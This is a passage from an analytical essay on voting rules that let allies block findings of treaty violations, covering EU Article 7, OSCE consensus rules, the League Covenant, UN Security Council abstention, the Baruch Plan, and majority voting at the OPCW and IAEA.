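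That is a sensible answer to reluctance, which stalled the earlier cases at least as much as the veto threats did, but it would not stop a determined ally from blocking action. As Rossi accepted, the Council cannot suspend even a single vote until leaders have unanimously found a breach, and Slovakia could have blocked that finding.

In *Tackling the Union's "Orbán Problem" Now* (Verfassungsblog, April 2025), Luke Dimitrios Spieker had suggested a way to win Slovakia's support. He expected Fico to block any case based on democracy or the rule of law "for fear of being next in line". He wanted the Commission instead to accuse Hungary of breaching solidarity by using vetoes that endangered the other members' security. Slovakia had less to fear from that precedent because in March it had joined the other members in publishing conclusions on Ukraine without Hungary. Spieker also wanted leaders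 to commit themselves to a deadline, perhaps a month, so that they could not postpone the vote indefinitely.

Unlike joint exclusion, this approach lets the ally keep its vote but gives it less reason to use it. Lawyers might dispute whether solidarity is a value that Article 7 protects, although the Court has described it as one. The approach also requires a charge that does not apply to the ally, which would have been hard to find with Poland and Hungary in 2018, when the EU was accusing both of undermining their courts.

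Spieker and Armin von Bogdandy later went further, arguing that a Hungarian vote obstructing sanctions on Russia would be void because it so gravely breached the EU's values. Verfassungsblog's *EU Sanctions and the Mirage of Unanimity* (2025), by Johannes Schäffer, recounts the dispute that followed. Van den Brink and Dawson objected that this argument used vague criteria to override specific voting rules. Rossi thought it more a provocation than a workable solution. Van den Brink and Dawson's objection also applies to joint exclusion by *effet utile*, but less strongly, because it is easier to establish whether a case is open than whether a vote breaches the EU's values.

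### Consensus minus two

One OSCE rule allows a decision without the consent of two states, but it was not designed for allies. In December 1992, ministers of the CSCE, as the OSCE was then called, met in Stockholm and changed the Valletta Mechanism, a procedure for settling disputes peacefully that experts had drafted in Malta in early 1991. According to the OSCE, the foreign ministers can now direct two states in a dispute to seek conciliation, even if both object. In conciliation, a third party hears both sides and suggests terms, which the two states can reject.

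The rule lets ministers act without the consent of two states that are in dispute with each other. If they applied it to Russia and Ukraine, they could disregard an objection from Russia, but also one from Ukraine, the victim of the invasion. Belarus could still object, as could any of the other 54 states. The rule would exclude Russia and Belarus together only if they had a dispute with each other, and then they would be unlikely to shield each other.

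Consensus minus two makes sense for a border dispute in which both governments are too proud to ask for help. Ministers do not have to decide who is at fault, and they cannot use it to condemn or suspend anyone. It therefore does not guard against shielding, and it does not really deal with violations.

The ministers have never used it. Friesendorf and Wolff attribute this to provisions that are "complicated and politically contested". Ministers probably also see little reason to spend political effort on forcing a government into conciliation when it can attend every session and concede nothing.

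### Joint exclusion among 20 parties

A new treaty could include joint exclusion, which would avoid the arguments about Article 354. Suppose it has 20 parties, and a finding of violation requires every eligible party to vote in favour. States A and B are allies, and each is accused of a violation. State C is friendly with both but has not been accused. The parties are voting on A's case.

| States without a vote on A's case | Eligible voters | Votes needed | Smallest blocking coalition | Allies that can still block |
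|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 19 | 1 | B or C |
| A and B | 18 | 18 | 1 | C |
| A, B and C | 17 | 17 | 1 | None of the three |

Joint exclusion stops B from protecting A, but C can still do so. As in the earlier ten-party example, a single state is enough to block a decision. Joint exclusion therefore works only if it covers every state willing to block.

Barring accused allies from voting on each other's cases would have stopped Poland and Hungary from protecting each other while neither had another declared protector, but it would not have worked once Slovakia replaced Poland as Hungary's protector.

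A finding can fail even without a committed ally like C. If each of the 18 remaining states had an independent 2% chance of voting no for its own reasons, the probability that all 18 would vote yes would be 0.98^18, or about 70%, so at least one state would block the finding about three times in ten. This is only a rough estimate because real governments influence one another, but the risk probably remains considerable even after joint exclusion removes a well-known protector. Majority rules reduce this remaining risk.

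If an accusation takes away a state's vote, the other 17 states also have an incentive to accuse C, because they cannot outvote it.

### Removing votes after an accusation

A pending accusation is the simplest trigger for joint exclusion, since everyone can see whether a case is open. It is also the easiest to abuse. If a third of the other parties can open a case, as under Article 7, then seven of the 20 parties are enough (a third of 19, rounded up). Those seven could accuse each of the other 13, and none of the 13 could then vote on any of the cases. The seven accusers would be the only voters left, so they could unanimously find against any state they had accused.

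The 13 accused states could retaliate by accusing the other seven. All 20 would then be accused, nobody could vote, and every case would stall. A guilty state that expected to lose would welcome that result.

Less extreme accusations can also cause trouble. If EU law had allowed joint exclusion, the Commission could have tried to remove Slovakia's vote on Hungary in 2025 by opening an Article 7 case against Slovakia. It might have had good grounds, since Spieker described Slovakia as following Hungary into illiberalism. But Fico could have said the real aim was to convict Orbán, and it would have been hard to prove him wrong. Accused governments already make such complaints. bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure* reports that Csaba Dömötör, a politician from Orbán's party, said the Parliament produced a report to discredit Hungary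 before every general election.

An accusation can have wide support and still be unjustified. In 2000, fourteen EU governments imposed diplomatic sanctions on Austria, without using Article 7, because a far-right party had joined its government. According to Kochenov, a panel of three experts concluded that the governments had no good reason for the sanctions.

A case can also outlast the government whose conduct prompted it, as Hungary's did. If a state with a pending case could not vote on other states' cases, the conduct of Orbán's government would bar Magyar's government from voting on a case against Slovakia.

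A treaty that used this trigger would need an independent panel to confirm that there was credible evidence before any state lost its vote over an accusation. The exclusion should also end after a fixed time, perhaps six months, unless the panel renewed it. To discourage accusations against C, the treaty could provide that a case opened after A's does not affect who votes on A. This would also stop A from disqualifying its accusers by accusing them in return, but a real accomplice that inspectors discovered late would keep its vote.

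The treaty should also set a minimum number of eligible voters. If at least 14 of the 20 parties had to remain eligible, the seven accusers in the example could not decide cases alone. But the minimum would also prevent the joint exclusion of seven real violators, so the treaty would need to send such cases to a court or an outside panel.

### Removing votes after a preliminary finding

Under Scheppele's stricter version, a state loses its vote on others' cases only after a formal warning, or preliminary finding, against it. This answers the objection that an accusation proves nothing, but the warning is hard to get. If four fifths must agree and only the accused state is excluded, a preliminary finding against B needs 16 of 19 votes, so four states can block it. A and C would need two more states to vote no or, if abstentions have the same effect, to abstain. B would then keep its veto over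 A's case. The EU never made a preliminary finding against either Poland or Hungary.

If 16 of the 20 states agree, they could issue preliminary findings against each of the other four, which would then lose their votes on one another's cases. The 16 could then make final findings unanimously among themselves. In practice, a four-fifths rule would have replaced unanimity. Parties willing to accept this might do better to adopt a four-fifths rule for final findings, which would be simpler and more honest. The two-stage version does at least require the majority to make a case against every state whose vote it removes.

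The strength of that protection depends on the standard of proof. A "clear risk" of a breach is a prediction, and a determined majority could find such a risk in almost any country. Joint exclusion should therefore require a preliminary finding about something that has already happened, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. Because the other parties have an interest in who votes next, inspectors or judges should make the finding. They should hear the state first and give their reasons in writing. The state should be able to appeal quickly, and the finding should expire unless the same body renews it. A and B should also receive their preliminary findings on the same day, so that neither loses its vote while the other can still vote.

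### Removing votes because of an alliance

A rule that jointly excludes states accused of violations or found in violation cannot bar C from voting, because C has done nothing wrong. A rule against voting on an ally's case could bar C, but it would have to define "ally".

A formal test, such as membership of the same defence pact, would be easy to apply. In a case against Russia, it would exclude Belarus and Russia's other treaty allies from voting. In a case against the United States, it would exclude every other NATO member. In an EU case against Hungary, which is in NATO, only Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta could vote. The test would disqualify many states that had no intention of shielding Hungary and miss friendly governments that had never signed a pact.

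A test based on conduct would be fairer. Hungary and Poland had publicly promised to block sanctions on each other before hearing the evidence, and a court could reasonably treat this as proof that neither would judge the other impartially. In Budapest in January 2024, Fico said beside Orbán that as long as he was prime minister he would never agree to Hungary being punished or losing its rights. The test could therefore have removed Slovakia's vote too, although Slovakia faced no case of its own. But it would catch fewer states once governments knew about it. Orbán announced his veto on the radio because he risked nothing by doing so, and a government that stood to lose its vote would make the same promise in private.

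The treaty also cannot treat a vote against a finding as evidence of an alliance. A state may honestly think the inspectors are wrong, and if dissent disqualified it, the unanimity requirement would mean nothing. Accusers would still be tempted to call any government that doubted their evidence an ally of the accused state. The accused state could reply that its accusers were allies too, perhaps of the country harmed by the violation, and ask to exclude them on the same grounds.

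The safest rule would exclude only states that have committed to vote a certain way whatever the evidence, whether to acquit or to convict. A court or arbitrator should decide whether such a commitment exists before the parties vote on the violation, with a short deadline so that disputes over who may vote do not delay the case for years. A weaker measure would let allies vote but require any state that opposes a finding of violation to publish its reasons. This would be harder to abuse because no state would lose its vote. It would embarrass some governments, but a government determined to protect an ally can usually find reasons to publish.

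## Have great powers accepted rules that exclude them?

Powerful states accepted exclusion rules in the founding treaties of both the League of Nations and the United Nations, even though such rules normally require a state's consent and powerful states have the least reason to give it. Under the League's Covenant of 1919, the votes of the parties to a dispute did not count in deciding whether members agreed about it. Under the UN Charter of 1945, a party to a dispute must abstain from some Security Council votes. In 1946 the United States proposed going further by removing the veto over punishments for breaking an atomic energy agreement, but the Soviet Union refused.

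### The League's Covenant

Under Article 5 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, most decisions required the agreement of every member represented at the meeting. The great powers that joined had permanent seats on the League's Council, so each could block most of its decisions, as could any small state with an elected seat. Articles 15 and 16 made exceptions to the unanimity rule.

Article 15 covered disputes that might lead to war and that the parties had not taken to a court or arbitrator. The Council investigated the dispute and tried to settle it. If it failed, it published a report with recommendations. A majority could adopt the report, but only a unanimous report bound members not to go to war with a party that complied with it. The parties' votes did not count towards unanimity. If the remaining members disagreed, each was free to take whatever action it considered necessary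 "for the maintenance of right and justice". Either party could also move the dispute to the Assembly, where every member sat. There a report needed the support of the Council's members and a majority of the rest, again not counting the parties.

This rule excluded the accuser as well as the accused, so it meets Hobbes's fairness objection better than consensus minus one or the EU's Article 7. It did not prevent shielding, though, because any other Council member could block a unanimous report. Even a unanimous report had limited effect, because it protected a party that accepted the recommendations but did not oblige anyone to act against a party that rejected them.

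Sanctions under Article 16 required no vote, so an ally of the offending state could not block them. A member that went to war in breach of the Covenant was automatically deemed to have committed an act of war against all the others, which had to cut off trade with it immediately. But the Covenant gave no institution the job of establishing whether a breach had occurred, so a government that wanted to keep trading could deny that one had.

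Expulsion did require a vote. The fourth paragraph of Article 16 allowed the Council to expel a member that had violated any of the League's covenants, if all the other members represented on the Council agreed. Any Council member except the accused state could therefore veto an expulsion.

### The Mosul opinion

The border dispute the Permanent Court considered in 1925 was over the province of Mosul, which Turkey claimed and Britain wanted for Iraq, then under British rule. The dispute came to the Council under the Treaty of Lausanne, the peace treaty with Turkey, and not under Article 15, so it was unclear whether the Covenant's exclusion applied. According to the Court's correspondence in *Advisory Opinion No. 12*, the Council asked whether its decision would be an arbitral award, a recommendation or simple mediation, whether the decision had to be unanimous, and whether the parties could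 vote.

The Permanent Court of International Justice answered on 21 November 1925 that the decision would be binding and had to be unanimous, but that the votes of Britain and Turkey would not count towards unanimity. The published summary of the opinion, *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne* (1925), links this answer to Articles 15 and 16 of the Covenant. The Court in effect treated the specific exceptions in those two articles as examples of a general principle.

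That was a bold step, and it looks bolder given the Court's defence of unanimity. The Court thought it hardly conceivable that the League could adopt resolutions affecting world peace against the will of the members who would bear most of the consequences, and in a border dispute those members are the parties. Jeutner made this point in the Völkerrechtsblog article and noted that the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht also regarded the opinion as a "bold piece of judicial legislation". Lauterpacht nevertheless praised the Court for trying to make the Covenant achieve its purpose.

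Turkey had particular reason to feel cheated. The Spectator (1925) reported that Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, had told the Turkish delegates at Lausanne that they would be able to vote. The magazine called this "an unfortunate slip". The Turkish representative, Munir Bey, protested that Mosul was too important to leave to the chances of arbitration.

Britain also lost its vote, although it was a permanent member of the Council. But the Council awarded most of the province to Iraq that December, so Britain turned out not to need its vote. Japan's case was a harder test. When Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the Council acted under Article 11, which had no exclusion rule, so Japan's vote counted. The Assembly then took up the dispute under Article 15 and adopted a report against Japan in February 1933. Japan voted no, but its vote did not count, and it announced its withdrawal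 from the League the following month.

### The expulsion of the Soviet Union

The League expelled only one member, the Soviet Union. On 14 December 1939, two weeks after the Soviet Union invaded Finland, the Assembly condemned the invasion and, according to Time's *The League*, asked members to give Finland whatever material and humanitarian help they could. The same day, the Council cited Article 16 and found that the Soviet Union had "placed itself outside the League of Nations" by its own act (League of Nations 1939, *Official Journal*).

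The Soviet Union had refused to attend, and many other governments avoided taking a position. Of the 39 states present in the Assembly, The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Expelled by League Vote* listed nine that abstained: Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Switzerland, China and Bulgaria. The Irish delegate, however, wrote in *Extracts from a report from Francis T. Cremins to Joseph P. Walshe* (Cremins, 1939) that the three Scandinavian states abstained only as far as the resolution related to sanctions, and that "no actual vote" was necessary after delegates had made their declarations. The Baltic states had reason to be cautious, because Soviet troops were on their territory. As with Tajikistan and Russia in 2022, their caution does not imply approval of the invasion.

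Finland, China, Yugoslavia and Greece abstained in the Council. Finland's abstention followed the principle of Article 15, under which both parties lose their votes, although the expulsion rule excluded only the accused state. The Zachor Foundation's *Soviet Union expelled from League of Nations* reports only seven votes in favour in a Council of 15, which would mean that four members, including the Soviet Union, did not take part. Three of the seven (South Africa, Bolivia and Egypt) had joined the Council only the day before.

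The foundation concludes that the League broke its own rules, but the Christian Science Monitor described the vote as unanimous. The disagreement is about abstentions, as it was in Hungary's case against the European Parliament. No member voted against expulsion, so the decision was unanimous if only yes and no votes counted. But the Covenant required "all the other Members" represented on the Council to concur, and a state that abstains has not obviously concurred. If abstaining does not count as concurring, an abstention by Greece alone would have been enough to block the expulsion. The wording favours that reading, so the expulsion was at best legally doubtful.

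The League had expelled a great power, the Soviet Union, but in unusual circumstances. Britain and France were already at war with Germany, the Soviet Union's partner in dividing Poland, and the League had little left to lose by expelling a member. In 1944, when the Soviet government was insisting that the new world organization act against aggressors only if the great powers agreed, a Soviet journal complained that the League had expelled the Soviet Union but not Italy, which had invaded Ethiopia.

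### The duty to abstain in the Security Council

Every member of the League's Council had a veto, but the founders of the United Nations kept it for only five states: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the independent research organization Security Council Report, describes how smaller states fought this at the San Francisco conference of 1945. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his own copy. The great powers argued that no one could expect them to take on serious duties to keep the peace under a decision they had not supported.

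The great powers accepted one limit, in Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that accompanies a standard handbook, reproduces the text. Decisions on matters of substance need nine of the Council's 15 votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", but "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and on related decisions about regional arrangements under Article 52(3).

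According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), the duty to abstain binds only a member that is itself a party to a dispute, and only when the Council votes on a matter of substance under Chapter VI or Article 52(3). This duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorize force. A permanent member can therefore lose its vote on recommendations for settling its dispute, but it can still veto measures to make it comply.

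The rule also applies to elected members, but it has little effect on their power to block a decision. Nine of the 15 members must vote in favor, so blocking a decision without a veto takes seven members (15 − 9 + 1). An elected member that is a party to a dispute needs six others to withhold their support whether it votes against or abstains, because the requirement stays at nine. The rule affects a permanent member much more, because it could block the decision alone if it were allowed to vote. When it must abstain, it needs six other members to withhold their support or another permanent member to use a veto.

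States at first observed the rule, Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. Security Council Report counts eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four involving India, three the United Kingdom and one Egypt. The British cases are the only ones in which a great power gave up its veto. The legal scholar Enrico Milano found 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. The last state to cite the rule as its reason for not voting was Argentina, in June 1960, when the Council considered Israel's seizure of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann on Argentine territory. The United Kingdom did not take part in a vote on Southern Rhodesia in 1980, when it was governing the territory before its independence as Zimbabwe, but it did not mention Article 27(3).

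Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?*, published shortly before the 2022 invasion, called the use of the abstention rule "sparing and inconsistent". The UN Charter does not say who decides whether a member is a party to a dispute, so in practice each member decides for itself.

### Russia's votes on Ukraine

On 15 March 2014, while Russia was annexing Crimea from Ukraine, it vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared the planned referendum there invalid. The Procedure of the UN Security Council places the draft within Chapter VI because it urged the parties to resolve their disagreement peacefully. Russia was clearly a party to the dispute, yet nobody on the Council said that it had to abstain as a party. Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known the rule well, or did not want to challenge Russia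 without wider support. The other permanent members may have feared that the rule would later be applied to them. Some EU governments had the same fear of a precedent when they hesitated to judge Hungary.

Russia used its veto again on 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion began, against a draft resolution deploring its aggression. This time Norway objected that, in the "spirit of the Charter", Russia should have abstained. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2022) gives the vote as 11 in favour, with China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining. Nine votes were enough and no other permanent member voted against the draft, so the Council would have adopted it if Russia had abstained.

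Whether Russia was legally obliged to abstain depends on which chapter of the Charter applied to the draft. The international lawyer Jennifer Trahan wrote in *Remarks by Professor Jennifer Trahan* that it arguably came under Chapter VI. Trahan thought that if other members had pressed this interpretation, it would have been clear that Russia could not veto the text. But Chapter VI covers peaceful settlement, which does not obviously include condemning aggression, and Russia could have replied that the draft belonged under Chapter VII.

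This uncertainty makes a resolution hard to draft. A mild text strengthens the argument that Russia must abstain, but gives Ukraine little practical help. Adding sanctions brings the text under Chapter VII, where Russia can veto it. Even if Russia had fully complied with Article 27(3), the Security Council could have done little more than EU ministers can do in the first stage of Article 7.

### Attempts to revive the rule

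Governments have complained about the neglect of Article 27(3) much more often since 2022. In September 2024, world leaders called for adherence to it in the Pact for the Future, a general statement on reforming international cooperation. According to Security Council Report, nine speakers from outside the Council, including Switzerland on behalf of a group of 27 states, demanded compliance in a November 2025 debate on the Council's working methods. No Council member did so, although Ecuador, Sierra Leone and Slovenia had raised the subject in recent years while holding elected seats.

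The complaints matter legally because without them a state could argue that decades of disuse had ended the rule. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, concluded that no custom or tacit agreement had ended it and that members still had to abstain. That seems right, since a rule does not end merely because the states it binds find it inconvenient. But no one has enforced Kato's conclusion against a permanent member.

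Security Council Report considers several remedies that would not require amending the Charter. Sponsors could write "Chapter VI" into their drafts, which would make it harder for a party to claim that another chapter applied. The General Assembly could define a "dispute" and a "party to a dispute", or ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. States could also sign a joint promise to abstain when the rule requires it.

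The sponsors could do the first of these alone and with little effort. A court opinion would carry more weight, but it would not bind Russia, and the judges might find the duty to abstain narrower than the governments requesting the opinion had hoped. The Council could settle the definitions itself, but its permanent members have little interest in reviving a limit on their own vetoes. They can also block any amendment to the Charter, because Article 108 requires all five to ratify it.

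### When a permanent member protects an ally

Article 27(3) has no effect on a permanent member that is not a party to the dispute. The United States has cast 94 vetoes since 1970, most often to protect Israel's interests. Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since the civil war there began in 2011, and China joined ten of those vetoes. The United States, Britain and France together vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. A permanent member that fights alongside its ally could arguably become a party too, but supplying weapons or diplomatic support would probably not be enough.

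Belarus filled this gap for Russia in the OSCE, but on the Security Council only four other states can block a decision alone. A permanent member that had to abstain would be safe if one of them vetoed the decision. China is the obvious candidate to protect Russia, since it has cast all 15 of its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia, but it abstained on Ukraine in February 2022. Either its support for Russia had limits, or it saw no need to cast a second veto when Russia's was enough.

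Since April 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate each Security Council veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. This resembles a rule requiring states to publish their reasons for shielding an ally. The research group Security Council Report thinks the debates have improved accountability but have not reduced the use of the veto. Permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986.

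### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for controlling a dangerous new technology is the American plan for atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented it to the 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would manage or own every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Because only the Authority could lawfully operate dangerous plants, the existence of one run by a government would be a warning, and inspectors would not have to work out what the government intended to do with it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

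An earlier American report, which supplied most of the technical plan, had avoided the question of the veto. Baruch wanted penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. Under the Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch therefore declared that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", though only in cases involving atomic energy.

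Baruch gave two main reasons. The first was speed. He estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing. But once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared secretly. A debate in the Security Council could take up much of that time. The second reason was that a country about to give up a winning weapon needed a guarantee that the others could not violate the agreement with impunity.

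Baruch proposed removing every veto over punishments, which went further than excluding the accused state. If only the accused state had lost its veto, any of the other four permanent members could still have shielded it. Baruch's proposal would have prevented allies from vetoing punishment too, and in that respect it was a better design than Article 27(3), paragraph 16 or Article 7.

### The Soviet objection

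Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which covered atomic weapons. He wanted states to ban the bomb first and work out the control system afterwards. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), in The Press, quoted him as saying that the veto should be kept "in any circumstances". According to Time's *International*, delegates who had welcomed Baruch's speech privately criticized the veto clause as "unrealistic".

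Gromyko set out the Soviet case most fully in a Security Council speech on 14 February 1947 (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He agreed that violators must be punished and said he had heard nobody argue otherwise. In his view, the question was whether the Council would follow the Charter or breach it in punishing them. Article 27 required the five powers to agree on sanctions, and he argued that abandoning this requirement would undermine the organization. He also said that the American proposal would create suspicion because it assumed that great powers would be the violators.

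The legal argument was weaker than it sounded, because states can make a new treaty with its own penalties. Warren Austin, the American representative, replied that the Charter might allow effective enforcement that did not depend solely on the Security Council. The commission's report suggested that a grave violation might justify self-defence, which no vote could prevent. But Gromyko was right that a separate treaty could not release the Security Council from its own voting rule.

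The political objection was stronger. While the Council debated whether the commission should try again, Gromyko warned that the majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions. The newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* has him saying that the Soviet people could not count on that majority's "benevolent attitude". He was talking about the Authority's power to interfere in a country's economy, but the same fear applied to sanctions.

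The membership of the Security Council at the time supports him. The Council had 11 members and the Charter then required seven votes, so without vetoes it would have taken five states to block a sanction. The Soviet Union could rely on Poland, but would have had to find three more among Australia, Belgium, Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Syria, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States would have needed four allies but had many more friendly states to choose from, so the same rule would have protected it while leaving the Soviet Union exposed to sanctions. Britain, France and China, which was not yet communist, all voted to give up their own vetoes in atomic cases, but they expected to be in the majority.

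The Soviet government did make one significant concession in late 1946, when it accepted permanent international inspection and Gromyko agreed that the inspecting body could take decisions by majority "in appropriate cases". The Soviet Union was thus willing to go without a veto over much of the inspectors' work, which would supply the evidence for a finding, provided it kept its veto over punishment.

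### How the negotiations ended

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of 1946. Time's *Atomic Age* criticized him for treating any suggested change as an outrage. It reported that when Gromyko asked for time to think, Baruch demanded an answer within three days. Several delegations tried to steer the discussion towards technical questions where agreement looked more likely, but the Americans kept returning to the veto.

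*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a New York Herald Tribune article, describes the commission's vote on 30 December. Gromyko asked the commission to remove the veto clause and called Baruch's claim that only would-be violators wanted a veto "light-minded". The Dutch delegate suggested voting on the clause separately to show how much the members agreed on, but did not insist. The report passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

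The majority had won a vote, but it needed the Soviet Union to join the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the plan was dead by early 1947, although discussion continued into 1948. The Security Council took up the commission's third and last main report on 22 June 1948 (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1948). The Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution approving the plan. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

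### How much the veto clause mattered

Kihss wrote on the day of the commission's vote that the veto over punishments was "the only major item of divergence". Later accounts give it a smaller role. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, describes the Soviet Union as "unwilling to surrender its veto power", but reports that the Soviets' stated reason for abstaining was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The disagreement about timing was at least as serious. The United States would not give up its bombs until controls were in place, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union could have faced punishment for building a bomb while the United States still had some.

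Soviet documents suggest that neither issue was decisive. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely, but they may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped them do so. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American ones.

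Gromyko's recollection is not neutral evidence, since it spreads the blame evenly between Stalin and Truman. But it fits the date of the Soviet programme and the order of his complaints in February 1947, when he began with the American monopoly and the lack of a ban and came to the veto only later. The plan would therefore probably have failed even without the veto clause. The clause still did some damage, because it gave the Soviet Union a respectable legal reason to refuse and took up time the delegates could have spent on inspection, on which the two sides were moving closer.

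The clause might have achieved little even if the Soviet Union had accepted it. Time's correspondent observed that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably be immoral enough to refuse its punishment. Without a veto, a majority could have ordered sanctions against a great power quickly and lawfully, but its members would still have had to impose them, and might have had to fight if the violator resisted.

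## How many allies does it take to block under other voting rules?

Baruch wanted a majority to be able to punish a violator even if its allies objected. Several organizations now decide compliance cases by majority vote. Others use reverse voting, under which a measure takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states do not use them to make weapons. Its Statute lets the 35-member Board of Governors find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority. The EU's budget conditionality rules let the Council withhold money from a member state by its usual qualified majority. The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts rulings in trade disputes unless every member present agrees to reject them (reverse consensus).

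| Decision | Eligible voters | Votes required | Does the accused state vote? | Allies it needs to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE, consensus minus one | 56 | No objection | No | 1 |
| EU Article 7, clear risk of a serious breach | 26 | 21 | No | 6 |
| EU Article 7, serious and persistent breach | 26 | No vote against | No | 1 |
| EU Article 7, suspension of rights | 26 | 19, with 65% of the population | No | 8, or fewer with more than 35% of the population |
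| EU budget conditionality | 27 | 15, with 65% of the population | Yes | 12, or as few as 3 if they are large |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Executive Council | 41 | 28 | If it holds a seat | 13 with a seat, 14 without |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Conference | 193 | Two thirds of yes and no votes | Yes | 64 if every party votes |
| IAEA Board | 35 | More than half of yes and no votes | If it holds a seat | 17 with a seat, 18 without, if every member votes |
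| WTO, reverse consensus | All members present | None, unless all agree to stop it | Yes | Every other member present, including the accuser |

An accused state keeps its vote on its own case under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's Statute, but blocking a decision under either takes a large group. A single ally can block a decision under consensus minus one, or an Article 7 finding of serious and persistent breach, even though both exclude the accused state from the vote.

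### When exclusion makes no difference

Suppose a body has 15 members and decides by a majority of all eligible members. If the accused state can vote, a decision needs eight votes, so the accused state and seven allies can block it by withholding their support. If the treaty removes the accused state from both the vote and the total, 14 members remain. A majority is still eight votes, so the accused state still needs seven allies to block the decision.

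In a body of this size, exclusion makes a difference only under unanimity.

| Rule in a 15-member body | Allies needed if the accused state votes | Allies needed if it is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0 | 1 |
| Four fifths | 3 | 3 |
| Two thirds | 5 | 5 |
| Simple majority | 7 | 7 |

These results depend on rounding. In a 16-member body, exclusion would raise the number of allies needed by one under all four rules. Exclusion never adds more than one, because it removes only one vote.

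Needing one extra ally matters a great deal to a state that could otherwise block alone, but much less to a state that already needs five or six. Lowering the voting threshold does more to stop a group of states from blocking than excluding the accused state does. With the accused state excluded, moving the 15-member body from unanimity to four fifths raises the number of allies needed from one to three, and moving to two thirds raises it to five. Two governments that had promised to protect each other, as Hungary and Poland had, could not block a finding under either of these lower thresholds.

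During the negotiations over Article 7, Austria and Italy proposed in 1996 that a qualified majority be able to impose sanctions, according to Wigler (2023) in *Can the European Union Effectively Protect the Rule of Law*. Other governments feared this would make sanctions too easy to trigger and insisted on unanimity.

### Suspending Syria's rights

Joint UN-OPCW investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November, Russia, Syria's main ally, vetoed the renewal of their mandate in the Security Council. According to The Trench, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention then called a special session of their Conference. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to create a team within the OPCW that could identify those responsible for attacks. Russia had only one vote in the Conference and could not block the decision.

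The team's first report led to a much closer vote. In July 2020 the Executive Council adopted its 90-day ultimatum to Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Condemns Syrian Regime over Sarin Attacks* reports that only Russia, China and Iran voted against. The decision needed at least 28 votes, so it would have failed if two of the 29 supporters had abstained.

In April 2021, the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights. The motion would have failed under the Council's rule, which counts all members and would have required 129 votes. Besides the states that abstained, 57 parties were absent, had not registered or could not vote because they owed money. Asharq Al-Awsat lists Syria among the 15 states against. Removing its vote would have raised the share of votes for suspension by less than one percentage point.

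Syria also lost support between the two Conference votes. Eight states that had voted against creating the investigation team in 2018 abstained in 2021, including India, South Africa and Vietnam. The Trench cautions that the figures do not show why these states changed their votes. Under the Conference's rule, each of these abstentions left Syria's side with one fewer vote.

Under OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office. Syria would regain these rights once the OPCW's director-general reported that it had completed the steps the Council had demanded. Quinn and Masterson (2021), in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, called this the first suspension of a member's rights since the OPCW began work in 1997.

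The suspension outlasted the government of Bashar al-Assad, which it was meant to punish. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference cited the new government's cooperation and authorized the Council to decide when to restore Syria's rights. The Council did so by consensus in July 2026, DW reported.

### Finding Iran in non-compliance

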